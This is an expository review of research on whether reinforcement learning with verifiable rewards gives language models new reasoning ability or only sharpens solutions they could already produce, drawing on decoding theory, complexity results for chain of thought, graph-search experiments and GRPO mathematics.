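# Whether Training on Verified Reasoning Traces Gives a Language Model Computation That Greedy Decoding Misses

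## Greedy decoding, reasoning traces, and what "unavailable" can mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, the program checks the final answer, and training makes solutions that passed more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that made the method central. Models get much better at mathematics and programming this way, but researchers disagree about why. Training may lead the model to carry out computation that it did not carry out before, or it may make the model reliably write correct solutions that it could already write but seldom did. Telling these apart requires knowing how a language model turns probabilities into text, because a model's default output is a poor guide to what else it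 can produce.

### From probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A rule for choosing the next token, called decoding, picks one of these. The chosen token is added to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

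Greedy decoding always takes the single most probable token, here "all", so a given model and prompt always yield the same text, the greedy path. Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners rarely use it with large models, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. The usual alternative is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. But the vocabulary holds tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and their combined probability is high enough that plain sampling eventually picks one, and the network then has to continue from that mistake. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed both faults in the early language model GPT-2, using a prompt about unicorns in the Andes. A search for high-probability text got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university, and plain sampling drifted into nonsense about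 "Bolivian Cavalleros".

Two adjustments can make sampling less random. One is temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. In the toy example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The other adjustment is top-p truncation, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

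Experiments on RLVR commonly use both. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sample at temperature 0.6 with p at 0.95. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.6 gives probabilities of about 0.55, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.03. The first three add up to 0.97, so the probability of "that", which the model originally put at 8 percent, drops to exactly zero.

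### The greedy path need not be the most probable text

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The model gives probability 0.6 to starting with "Add" (and then adding the numbers one by one) and 0.4 to starting with "Pair" (1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on). "Add" has three possible continuations, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while "Pair" has one with probability 0.9. If each continuation counts as a single step, greedy decoding chooses "Add" and then its most probable continuation, producing a text with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It misses the pairing solution, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, because "Pair" is less probable than "Add" as the first word.

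Lowering the temperature does not help. At 0.5, the chance of opening with "Add" rises from 0.60 to 0.69. More generally, according to *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), low-temperature sampling favours tokens with many mediocre continuations over tokens with a few very likely ones. Checking every text to find the most probable one is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10<sup>40</sup> texts of just ten tokens, as the textbook chapter *Beam Search* calculates.

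The most probable text may still be wrong. A model trained only to predict text has learned what people tend to write next, which on a hard problem may well be a common mistake.

### Reasoning traces, verifiers and the training loop

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Writing the trace is part of the computation, because each token becomes input for the next step. Once the model has written "50 pairs, each adding up to 101", it only has to multiply 50 by 101. An early mistake also stays in the text and becomes input for later steps.

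A verifier is a program that checks an output, either by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored one or by running unit tests on code. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ask the model to put its answer in a box, and they grade the last box in the response. The verifier usually ignores the trace. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) describes the scheme for DeepSeek-R1, in which a response earns one yes-or-no reward for the right answer and another for the required format. The reasoning itself earns nothing, so a muddled trace that reaches the right answer scores as well as a sound one.

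*ReSyn* (2026) describes a training loop in which the model generates a group of candidate solutions to a question, the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each, and the update makes the passing solutions more likely and the failing ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model. In their own training runs, Yue and colleagues took 128 problems at a time and sampled eight responses to each. If all eight fail, there is no correct response for the correctness reward to reinforce, and much of the later argument depends on this fact.

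Two families of methods fit that description. The simpler one discards the failed traces and fine-tunes the model on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) works this way, as do the methods called expert iteration. Policy-gradient methods use the failures too. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to estimate how well a response should do, and rewards the response for beating the estimate. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the second network and compares each response with the others in its group. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO the de facto algorithm for RLVR.

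The split between supervised and reinforcement methods matters less than their names suggest. Li and Liu (2026) argue in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that knowing which kind of method was used is not enough to tell whether a model gained anything new, and that one should ask where the candidate solutions came from. In the simplest versions of both, the model itself generates them.

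The question became prominent with DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that under this kind of training a model began to check and reconsider its own work, even though it was rewarded only for its answer and format. Reinforcement learning had already produced programs that found their own strategies for Go and Atari games, and according to Yue and colleagues, many researchers believed language models were now doing the same.

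Here the base model is the language model before training with a correctness reward, and the trained model is the same model afterwards. The base model may already have had a good deal of other training. Yue and colleagues start their mathematics comparisons from models that have only been pretrained, but their programming comparisons from models that have also been trained to follow instructions. The main comparison in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a small model already trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1.

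### Four senses of "available"

Was a given solution unavailable to the base model? That depends on which of these one means by "available":

1. Expressible: some setting of the network's weights would produce it.
2. In the support: the base model, with the weights it has, gives it a probability above zero.
3. Reachable: it is likely to appear within a stated, affordable number of samples from the base model.
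4. On the greedy path: the base model writes it when it always takes its most probable next token.

Expressibility, meaning what a network can compute under some setting of its weights, cannot distinguish the two models, because the trained model is the base model's network with different weights. It sets the same limit on both, and that limit depends on how long a trace the network may write.

Support is a nearly useless test for the opposite reason, which is that almost everything passes. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives positive probability to every token and therefore to every finite text that the generation rules permit, as Wu and colleagues point out. Even a network with random weights gives positive probability to every published proof. Yue and colleagues concede that their own measurements have the same problem, since even drawing tokens uniformly from the dictionary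 would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Truncation does produce real zeros, as it did for "that" in the toy example, but they come from the decoding rule, and setting p to 1 removes them. Qu (2026) also notes in *Primitives and Paths* that a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. So if support refers to untruncated softmax probabilities, saying that training stays within the base model's support rules out almost nothing.

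Whether a solution is reachable depends on how many samples are drawn. If one sample solves a problem with probability s, then at least one of k independent samples solves it with probability 1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>. If s is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 12 percent with 128 samples, 64 percent with 1,024, and close to certainty with 16,384, the largest budget that Wu and colleagues use. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs passes the verifier. A claim that something is unreachable means little without k and the decoding settings. Qu gives the examples of a solution that turns up once in five attempts and one that turns up once in 100,000. Training could amplify either, but a training run will sample the second far less often.

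It also matters what counts as the same solution. If each token of a 1,000-token trace has probability 0.95, the exact trace has a probability of about 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup> and is very unlikely to be sampled twice. If only an exact match counts, nearly every long trace is unreachable, including the ones a model has just written. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the probability of all correct responses to a question. However, their measure counts a lucky guess as a solution, and it gives no extra credit for an unusual method if a common one gets the same answer.

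Li and Liu describe a landscape rather than a single threshold. Some behaviours lie in "basins", where ordinary sampling routinely finds them. Others lie in "tails", where greedy decoding misses them but more samples find them. Still others lie behind "barriers", which the model can cross only through a series of individually improbable steps. Behaviours in tails and behind barriers can look the same from one attempt, but their prospects under training are quite different.

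The greedy path is the narrowest of the four tests, and a small change in probability can alter its result. In the example of the sum, greedy decoding switches to the pairing solution once training moves a little over 0.1 of probability from "Add" to "Pair". The greedy answer could then go from wrong to right, even though more than one in three samples already gave the pairing solution before training. Both sides of the dispute therefore accept that training can give a model solutions that the base model's greedy decoding misses. They disagree about whether training can give it solutions that the base model also misses when it gets many tries. This is why the argument is mostly about reachability and the greedy path, and about how much of a gain on the greedy path comes from solutions that were already reachable.

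### A new route, or new computation at each token

The word "computation" is also ambiguous. The network produces each token by making one pass over the text so far. A trained model may solve a problem because it writes something different early on, even though the base model would have made every later pass just as well from the same text. In that case, the model writes different text but its per-token computation is unchanged. Training may instead change the pass itself, so that the trained network computes something the base network does not from identical text.

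In the example, a model that learns to open with "Pair" has only found a new route, because the base model could already finish the problem from there. If the base model reliably failed to multiply 50 by 101 with the pairing already on the page, and the trained model succeeded, then something inside the forward pass would have changed. A natural check is to give the base model the trained model's partial trace and see whether it can continue. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because training alters the weights in either case, and preferring "Pair" over "Add" is already a small change in what the network computes. But changing which next token a model prefers is still different from enabling a calculation it could not do before.

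The two distinctions also cut across each other. The base model can take every step of a trace correctly when given the right lead-in, yet would not assemble the whole trace in a million samples. For this reason, Qu separately measures how often the model produces a complete solution and whether it can carry out each component skill when someone else handles the composition.

### Better selection or new computation

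Yue and colleagues hold the first position, better selection. They argue that the trained model's reasoning paths are already in the base model's output distribution. Training biases the distribution toward paths that earn reward, so the model finds a correct one in fewer attempts, but its reasoning ability remains "bounded by" that of the base model. Karan and Du call this idea distribution sharpening, meaning that the trained model's distribution is a sharper version of the base model's, with more probability on outputs that were already likely. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in their own *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe the result as turning success in at least one of several attempts into success on the first. Proponents of this view don't deny that the gains are large or useful. Yue and colleagues also restrict their claim to current methods, and hope that better exploration or longer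 interaction with an environment will overcome the limit.

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, defend the second position in a 2025 blog post. They accept that training can raise reward by sharpening alone when traces are short, problems are narrow and the reward is only 0 or 1, but they argue that under better conditions it leads to discovery. A base model has basic skills, such as solving a subproblem, checking a step or revising a plan, and it is often better at checking an answer than at producing one. A trace with more attempts, checks and revisions is more likely to end in a correct answer, so training reinforces it, and the next round of training starts from a model that chains its skills for longer. After enough rounds, they argue, the model follows a general procedure, in traces that the base model would hardly ever sample.

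Setlur and Kumar count the chain of skills as new, so their position doesn't require the individual skills to be new and could be true even if the computation at each token changed little. Someone who thinks of ability as a stock of skills will still call this selection, but someone who asks what the base model could produce in any practical number of attempts will call it new computation.

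## Why one long trace can do what many short ones cannot

The problems a network can solve depend on how much it may write before it answers, and training with a correctness reward often makes traces longer, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. If a problem needs a long chain of dependent steps, a base model that writes short traces may fail however many times it tries, because each attempt is too short to include all the steps. Complexity theory supports a fairly narrow version of this argument.

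### What one pass can compute

Most language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines what the layer below computed at that position and at earlier ones. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer prompt adds computation but no more sequential steps. A network with 40 layers does 40 steps, each depending on the one before, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

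Theorists study this limit with Boolean circuits, networks of simple gates that work on bits. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates between an input and the output. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. These circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, each with any number of inputs. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results on transformers without a trace still place them in TC<sup>0</sup>.

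TC<sup>0</sup> includes adding up a long list of numbers, because the additions can be done in parallel. Tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements, or deciding whether two points in a network are connected, seems to have no such shortcut. Under standard conjectures these problems lie outside TC<sup>0</sup>, so no choice of weights would let a transformer solve them in one pass for inputs of every size. A fixed transformer can still handle small cases, and more layers let it handle somewhat larger ones.

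### What written steps add

A model can overcome the limit of a single pass by writing a token and reading it back, because the next pass can start from the result of the last one. A trace of 1,000 tokens gives the model 1,000 passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much computational power these extra passes add for an input of n tokens.

| Length of trace | What a transformer can solve |
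|---|---|
| None | At most TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log n tokens | At most L, the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| About n tokens | Among other things, any task of tracking a machine with finitely many states |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A logarithmic trace is only about ten tokens long for an input of 1,000 tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem where it helps. Their proof for longer traces shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by generating one token per machine step. The transformer uses attention over the trace to recover what the machine last wrote in the relevant place. The construction needs an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of normalising the numbers inside the network.

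Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for networks that round every number to a fixed number of bits. With T written tokens, such a network can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The network in their proof always outputs its most probable next token, so it runs the whole algorithm under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding therefore does not in itself prevent serial computation, and if a base model's greedy path falls short, the cause is its particular weights. But these proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and a given base model may not have them.

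*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that holds for every transformer, regardless of training. If filler text replaces the finished trace just before the model answers, only a constant number of passes contribute to the answer, so accuracy can't exceed the best that a constant-depth circuit achieves on the task. For tracking rearrangements of five objects, that ceiling is chance level. Small transformers that had learned to write a trace solved every length from 8 to 128 rearrangements but, as predicted, fell to chance when the researchers erased the trace. Models trained with GRPO or PPO showed the same drop.

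This bears on whether training changes the route the model takes or the computation at each token. On a task of this kind, once the input is long enough, no amount of training can fit the serial work into one pass, so any gain has to come through what the model writes. Mathematics benchmarks are less clearly like this. Erasing the trace lowered open reasoning models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of mathematics problems. But nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems, and a model that has learned to write out its work may be bad at answering immediately for other reasons.

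### Why a vote over short traces stays shallow

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared one long trace with many short ones. Their task uses a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs. The model receives the edges in random order, a start node s, and two candidate targets. A chain of edges links s to exactly one target, and the model has to say which. The graph has two separate pieces with the same structure, one containing s and the right target and the other the wrong one, so the targets look alike until the model follows the edges.

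A transformer with a trace of polynomial length can solve every such problem by exploring outward from s until it meets a target. The paper's first theorem covers traces limited to a constant number of tokens, with the answer decided by a majority vote over any polynomial number of traces. It assumes that TC<sup>0</sup> does not contain all of L. Because connectivity is among the hardest problems in L, this amounts to assuming that constant-depth circuits cannot decide it. Under that assumption, for infinitely many graph sizes n, there is a graph on which the vote is right with probability below 1/2 + 1/n, which is at best slightly better than a coin flip.

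The proof turns the whole voting procedure into one shallow circuit:

1. A TC<sup>0</sup> circuit can approximate one pass of the transformer very closely.
2. Sampling C tokens means stacking C of these circuits and feeding in some random bits. If C is constant, the depth is still constant.
3. Running many traces side by side adds width but no depth.
4. The vote itself is a single majority gate.
5. Repeating the procedure and voting again makes errors so rare that one fixed string of random bits works for every input of a given size. The circuit can have that string built in.

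If the vote did reliably better than a coin flip on every large graph, the result would be a TC<sup>0</sup> circuit for connectivity, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem has three limitations. It assumes that trace length stays constant as problems grow, which is rarely true of real traces. It proves only that some hard graphs exist. It also concerns a vote, which is a stricter test than pass@k, where one correct sample is enough. If a problem has two possible answers and the verifier checks only the answer, a model that guessed at random would score about 99.9 percent on pass@10.

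### Two paths and a chain of bridges

To study longer traces, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler search procedure. It can get information about the graph only by querying a node, which returns that node's neighbours. They use the number of queries as a proxy for the length of the trace.

In the first example, the graph is two separate paths of L nodes each, with shuffled labels. The start node s is at one end of a path, and the targets are at the far ends of the two paths. Following the path from s takes L − 1 queries and always gives the right answer. With (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer, which is less than half as many, any procedure is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. So few queries must leave a gap, meaning a pair of neighbouring positions that the procedure has not examined on either path. The two paths could run straight on or cross over at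 that gap, and both possibilities fit the query results but lead to different answers.

This isn't very surprising, because a trace that short cannot contain a connecting path. The second example, the bridge graph, is more interesting because the gap remains even when the trace is long enough to contain the shortest path. The graph has d intersections in a row, and two routes lead from each one to the next, a short one of length l and a long one of length 2l, so the shortest path through has length ld. The search must work outward from s, and the two routes are indistinguishable until it has followed one for l steps. Each intersection therefore takes l queries with probability at most 1/2, and at least 2l otherwise.

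The average is at least 1.5l per intersection, so a search with a budget well below 1.5ld needs an unusual run of lucky guesses. For any δ between 0 and 1, the theorem gives these bounds:

- With at most (1 − δ) × 1.5ld queries, any search is right with probability at most 1/2 + exp(−0.75δ²d).
- With (1 + δ) × 2ld queries, a suitable search is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−0.5δ²d).

A majority vote over the shorter searches needs exponentially many runs in d to be right even two-thirds of the time. With 20 intersections and a budget of exactly ld, a search has to guess right at every intersection, and its chance of doing so is at most about one in a million. Tripling the budget guarantees success because the search can then try every route.

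The exponential gap has been proved for search procedures, not transformers. Mirtaheri and colleagues argue that a fixed-depth network can look only a few edges ahead, which would make it behave like such a search, but they acknowledge that they have not proved this.

### What trained models did on these graphs

They tested the idea by training small four-layer transformers from scratch on bridge graphs, this time with dead ends added. One model trained on traces that gave only the shortest path to the target, and another on paths that could include the long routes. A third trained on records of depth-first search, which follows one route until it gets stuck, then goes back to an earlier intersection and tries another. All three trained on the same number of tokens. A trace passed only if it started at s, ended at a target, and moved along real edges from nodes it had already listed.

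With greedy decoding at depth 5, the depth-first-search model was perfect, the path model produced a valid trace 11.16 percent of the time, and the shortest-path model never did. Across depths, the shortest-path model's results were consistent with guessing at every intersection. The start node has three exits and each later intersection has four unexplored ones, with only one exit at each on the shortest route, so guessing succeeds with probability 1/(3 × 4<sup>d−1</sup>) at depth d, or 1 in 768 at depth 5. The model's training data contained only correct shortest routes, but it couldn't look far enough ahead to identify one, and it had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

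Sampling more traces helped about as much as independent guesses would. At depth 5, each trace has a 1 in 768 chance of being valid, so it takes about 2,300 traces for a 95 percent chance of at least one valid trace, which may be feasible with large-scale sampling. If the formula still holds at depth 10, the same chance would take about 2.4 million traces, while a record of the search would only need to be about twice as long as at depth 5.

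Longer traces could also make up for having fewer layers. Two-layer models failed on the deeper graphs when their training traces listed only newly visited nodes, but succeeded when the traces also included each backtracking step.

Mirtaheri and colleagues then tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, including one trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, on a small bridge graph. Accuracy stayed near chance until the traces reached roughly 1,000 tokens, and voting over up to 64 traces helped only beyond that length. But the threshold does not cleanly measure serial computation, because the models used many of those tokens to describe their general approach, and the experimenters made the short traces by cutting off long ones rather than by having a model try to be brief.

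The experiment closest to RLVR started from the path model at depth 3. In each round of STaR, the model attempted 500,000 problems and then trained on its own traces that had passed the check. After four rounds, accuracy rose from 21.16 to 92.02 percent. The traces had grown longer, and the model now backtracked, which none of its original training traces did. The initial model had occasionally recovered from a wrong turn by accident, producing a valid trace longer than any it had learned from, and training then reinforced such traces. Setlur and Kumar describe a very similar process, although the verifier here checked the path itself and not only the answer.

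The path model seldom carried out the longer procedure on its first try, but it could easily reach solutions at this depth by sampling several traces. If each trace succeeds independently with probability 0.21, at least one of ten will succeed 91 percent of the time, close to the trained model's success rate with a single trace. The experiment shows how a correctness reward can make a model search for longer, but it doesn't show that training lets a model solve problems that were out of reach at the start.

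### From short traces to base models

If RLVR teaches a model to write longer traces, drawing more samples of the base model's usual length may not achieve the same result. On a bridge graph, a thousand short attempts can each fail at the same kind of choice, and none can use the results of another. Someone who compares the two models only by counting samples could miss this.

However, the theorems only compare long traces with short ones, so they don't show that trained models differ from base models, which can also write long traces. A user can ask a base model to think step by step or force it to continue by replacing its end-of-text token with "Wait". A fair test would let the base model write at the same length as the trained model, and the result would depend on how good the base model's long traces are.

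Also, even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) addresses this problem for depth-first search with backtracking, as other theoretical work has for parity. It analyses how training proceeds and proves that two layers are enough for the task but one is not. The proof covers only one algorithm on graphs, a very different setting from training on competition problems.

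*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from ordinary language models. Each model was given a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then a list of words whose numbers it had to add up. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Without a trace, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not handle more than six words with 80 percent accuracy. With a trace, its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, handled over 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. In a smaller test, Gemma 3 12B took a majority vote over direct answers, using as many tokens as a trace would. The vote helped only slightly and did much worse than the trace.

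The theorems cannot explain this result, even though it fits the pattern they predict, because adding a list of numbers is in TC<sup>0</sup>, so a transformer could in principle learn to do it in one pass. Sinha and colleagues point this out, and they repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which they place in a class that theorists generally believe to be larger. Without a trace, the models failed to multiply even two matrices. That takes only eight multiplications and four additions, so a limit that applies as inputs grow cannot explain the failure. In practice, then, traces help even where no theorem shows they are necessary, because ordinary training has not taught the network to do the work in a single pass.

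Long traces also need reliable steps, which the theorems assume. If each step is right with probability p and the model never corrects itself, all t steps are right with probability p<sup>t</sup>. At p = 0.99 this falls below one half after 69 steps, and at 0.999 after 693. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without a trace made more errors when the text contained their own earlier errors. The Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which had gone through reinforcement learning, stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may mean that training helps a model keep a long computation accurate as well as making it longer. But the thinking models' context no longer included their earlier traces, which may explain some of the difference.

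### More length or more samples on competition mathematics

On competition problems, extra samples can help more than extra length. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested several models that already wrote long traces. They removed the final answer from a finished solution, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue, repeating this for 40 rounds. They compared this with drawing ten independent solutions. On 90 AIME problems, the independent solutions included a correct answer to more problems for the same number of tokens, both for QwQ and for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

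Revising rarely helped because the models turned fewer than 10 percent of wrong answers into right ones. The DeepSeek-derived model kept its original wrong answer 72 percent of the time. Correct solutions were also shorter on average than incorrect solutions to the same problem. This difference in length alone is weak evidence against long traces, since a model may write more when it is stuck.

These findings are compatible with the graph experiments. Each of Zeng and colleagues' independent samples was a long trace, allowed up to 32,000 tokens, and accuracy fell significantly when they set the limit below 16,000. Mirtaheri and colleagues likewise conclude that parallel sampling becomes the better use of compute once traces are long enough. A problem may need a minimum amount of sequential work, after which making a new attempt can be more useful than rechecking the existing one. Results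 also vary among sequential methods. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) mentions work by Sharma and Chopra in which a sequential form of voting beat the parallel form at equal compute.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) studied why revision stalls. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8 percent of runs had settled into a small set of recurring answers within four rounds. Switching between two models during a run made this less common, and these runs found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than parallel sampling with the same compute. So sequential work can reach answers that repeated sampling misses if it keeps producing new ideas. But the method needs a second model, so this result is weak evidence of what one base model could do alone.

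Training probably also adds something besides length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small reasoning model to keep to a length stated in the prompt. Its accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the trace doubled in length. But one version also beat a comparable model without reasoning training at about the same length. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, it scored 46.2 percent with about 720 tokens, against 41.0 percent with about 750 for the other model. A second version, trained to hit the requested length exactly, scored only 41.2 percent. Both versions descended from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the five-point gain may come partly from a stronger model's examples and not only from the correctness reward.

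## How a correctness reward changes which trace greedy decoding follows

A small shift in probability can change which trace greedy decoding follows, as in the example of the sum. Whether training produces such a shift depends on how a correctness reward moves probability between traces.

### The policy gradient and GRPO

Let x be a problem and y a complete output, meaning the trace and the final answer together. A model with weights θ writes y with probability π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x). The reward r(x, y) is 1 if y passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. The model's success rate on x is the total probability of its passing outputs:

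p<sub>θ</sub>(x) = Σ<sub>y</sub> π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) r(x, y)

RLVR tries to maximise the average of this success rate over the training problems. There are far too many possible outputs to add up the sum directly, but a few samples are enough to estimate its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the success rate fastest. The estimate relies on a fact from calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, which gives

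∇p<sub>θ</sub>(x) = Σ<sub>y</sub> π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, and only the passing ones contribute. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, updates the weights with a sampled estimate of this average. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that the update looks like ordinary next-token training, except that the model wrote the training text. A trace's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token in a passing trace gets the same weight, whether or not it helped.

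Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the gradient the same on average, because probabilities always sum to 1, and a well-chosen constant makes the estimate less noisy. It also gives failing outputs a negative weight. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its constant from a group of G outputs to the same problem. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each output an advantage:

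A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The full objective also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. With rewards of 0 and 1, if k of the G outputs pass, each passing output gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failing one gets −√(k/(G − k)). If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven succeed, each success gets 0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) describes GRPO as mostly reinforcing successes while they are rare and mostly penalising failures once failures are rare.

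### Groups with no success

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when k of a group's G attempts pass, the update for that problem equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G, times the difference between the average gradients of the passing and failing attempts. For a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 with four successes, 0.33 with one, and 0 with none.

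If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts in a group of G all succeed or all fail with probability p<sup>G</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. For a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a success with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.8 percent, so more than 99 percent of such groups give the model no training signal for solving it. With groups of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, only 6 percent contain a success. One alternative is to keep sampling until the group contains both a success and a failure, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average. That is about 10 attempts for a success rate of 0.1 and 1,000 for a success rate of 0.001.

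Unanimous groups are common even on ordinary training problems. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates, but according to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), the hardest problems are among those most likely to be discarded.

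Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of policy gradient can make progress. This is true when the model trains on a single problem, but training on other problems may still raise the model's success rate on that one.

Variants of the algorithm differ mainly in how they weight problems against one another. Davis and Recht show that REINFORCE maximises the average success rate p, that a form of filtering and fine-tuning maximises the average of log p, and that GRPO with large groups maximises approximately the average of arcsin √p. Per unit of improvement, REINFORCE gives a problem the model solves 1 percent of the time the same weight as one it solves half the time, GRPO gives it about 5 times the weight, and the logarithm gives it 50 times. But all three functions increase with p, so for a single problem they have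 the same best solution, which is to put all the probability on passing outputs. The choice of algorithm therefore does little to settle whether RLVR only selects.

### The best possible model for a single problem

Many outputs may pass, and the reward does not determine how a model should divide its probability among them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, warn that a model trained on reward alone may collapse onto a single output. The usual remedy is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a single problem, training then maximises

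Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π<sub>base</sub>(y|x))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best distribution:

1. The probabilities must sum to 1, so add a term λ(Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y|x) − 1) to the objective.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero: r(x, y) − β(log(π(y|x)/π<sub>base</sub>(y|x)) + 1) + λ = 0.
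3. Rearrange: log π(y|x) = log π<sub>base</sub>(y|x) + r(x, y)/β + a constant that is the same for every y.
4. Take exponentials: π*(y|x) ∝ π<sub>base</sub>(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

With a reward of 0 or 1, this multiplies the odds of success by e<sup>1/β</sup>. If the base model solves the problem 1 percent of the time, a β of 0.2 raises its success rate to 60 percent, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 99.6 percent. Mroueh derives a solution of the same form for GRPO, with an exponent that also depends on the current success rate, and proves that repeated rounds converge to a success rate above the reference model's.

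As β approaches 0, the probability of each failing output approaches 0, and that of each passing output approaches π<sub>base</sub>(y|x)/p, where p is the base model's success rate. This limit is the base model's distribution conditioned on being correct. Korbak and colleagues describe the general formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. They also note that rejection sampling can sample from such a distribution without any training, by drawing outputs from the original model and discarding the unacceptable ones. Getting a passing output takes 1/p draws on average, which is four at a success rate of 0.25 and a thousand at 0.001.

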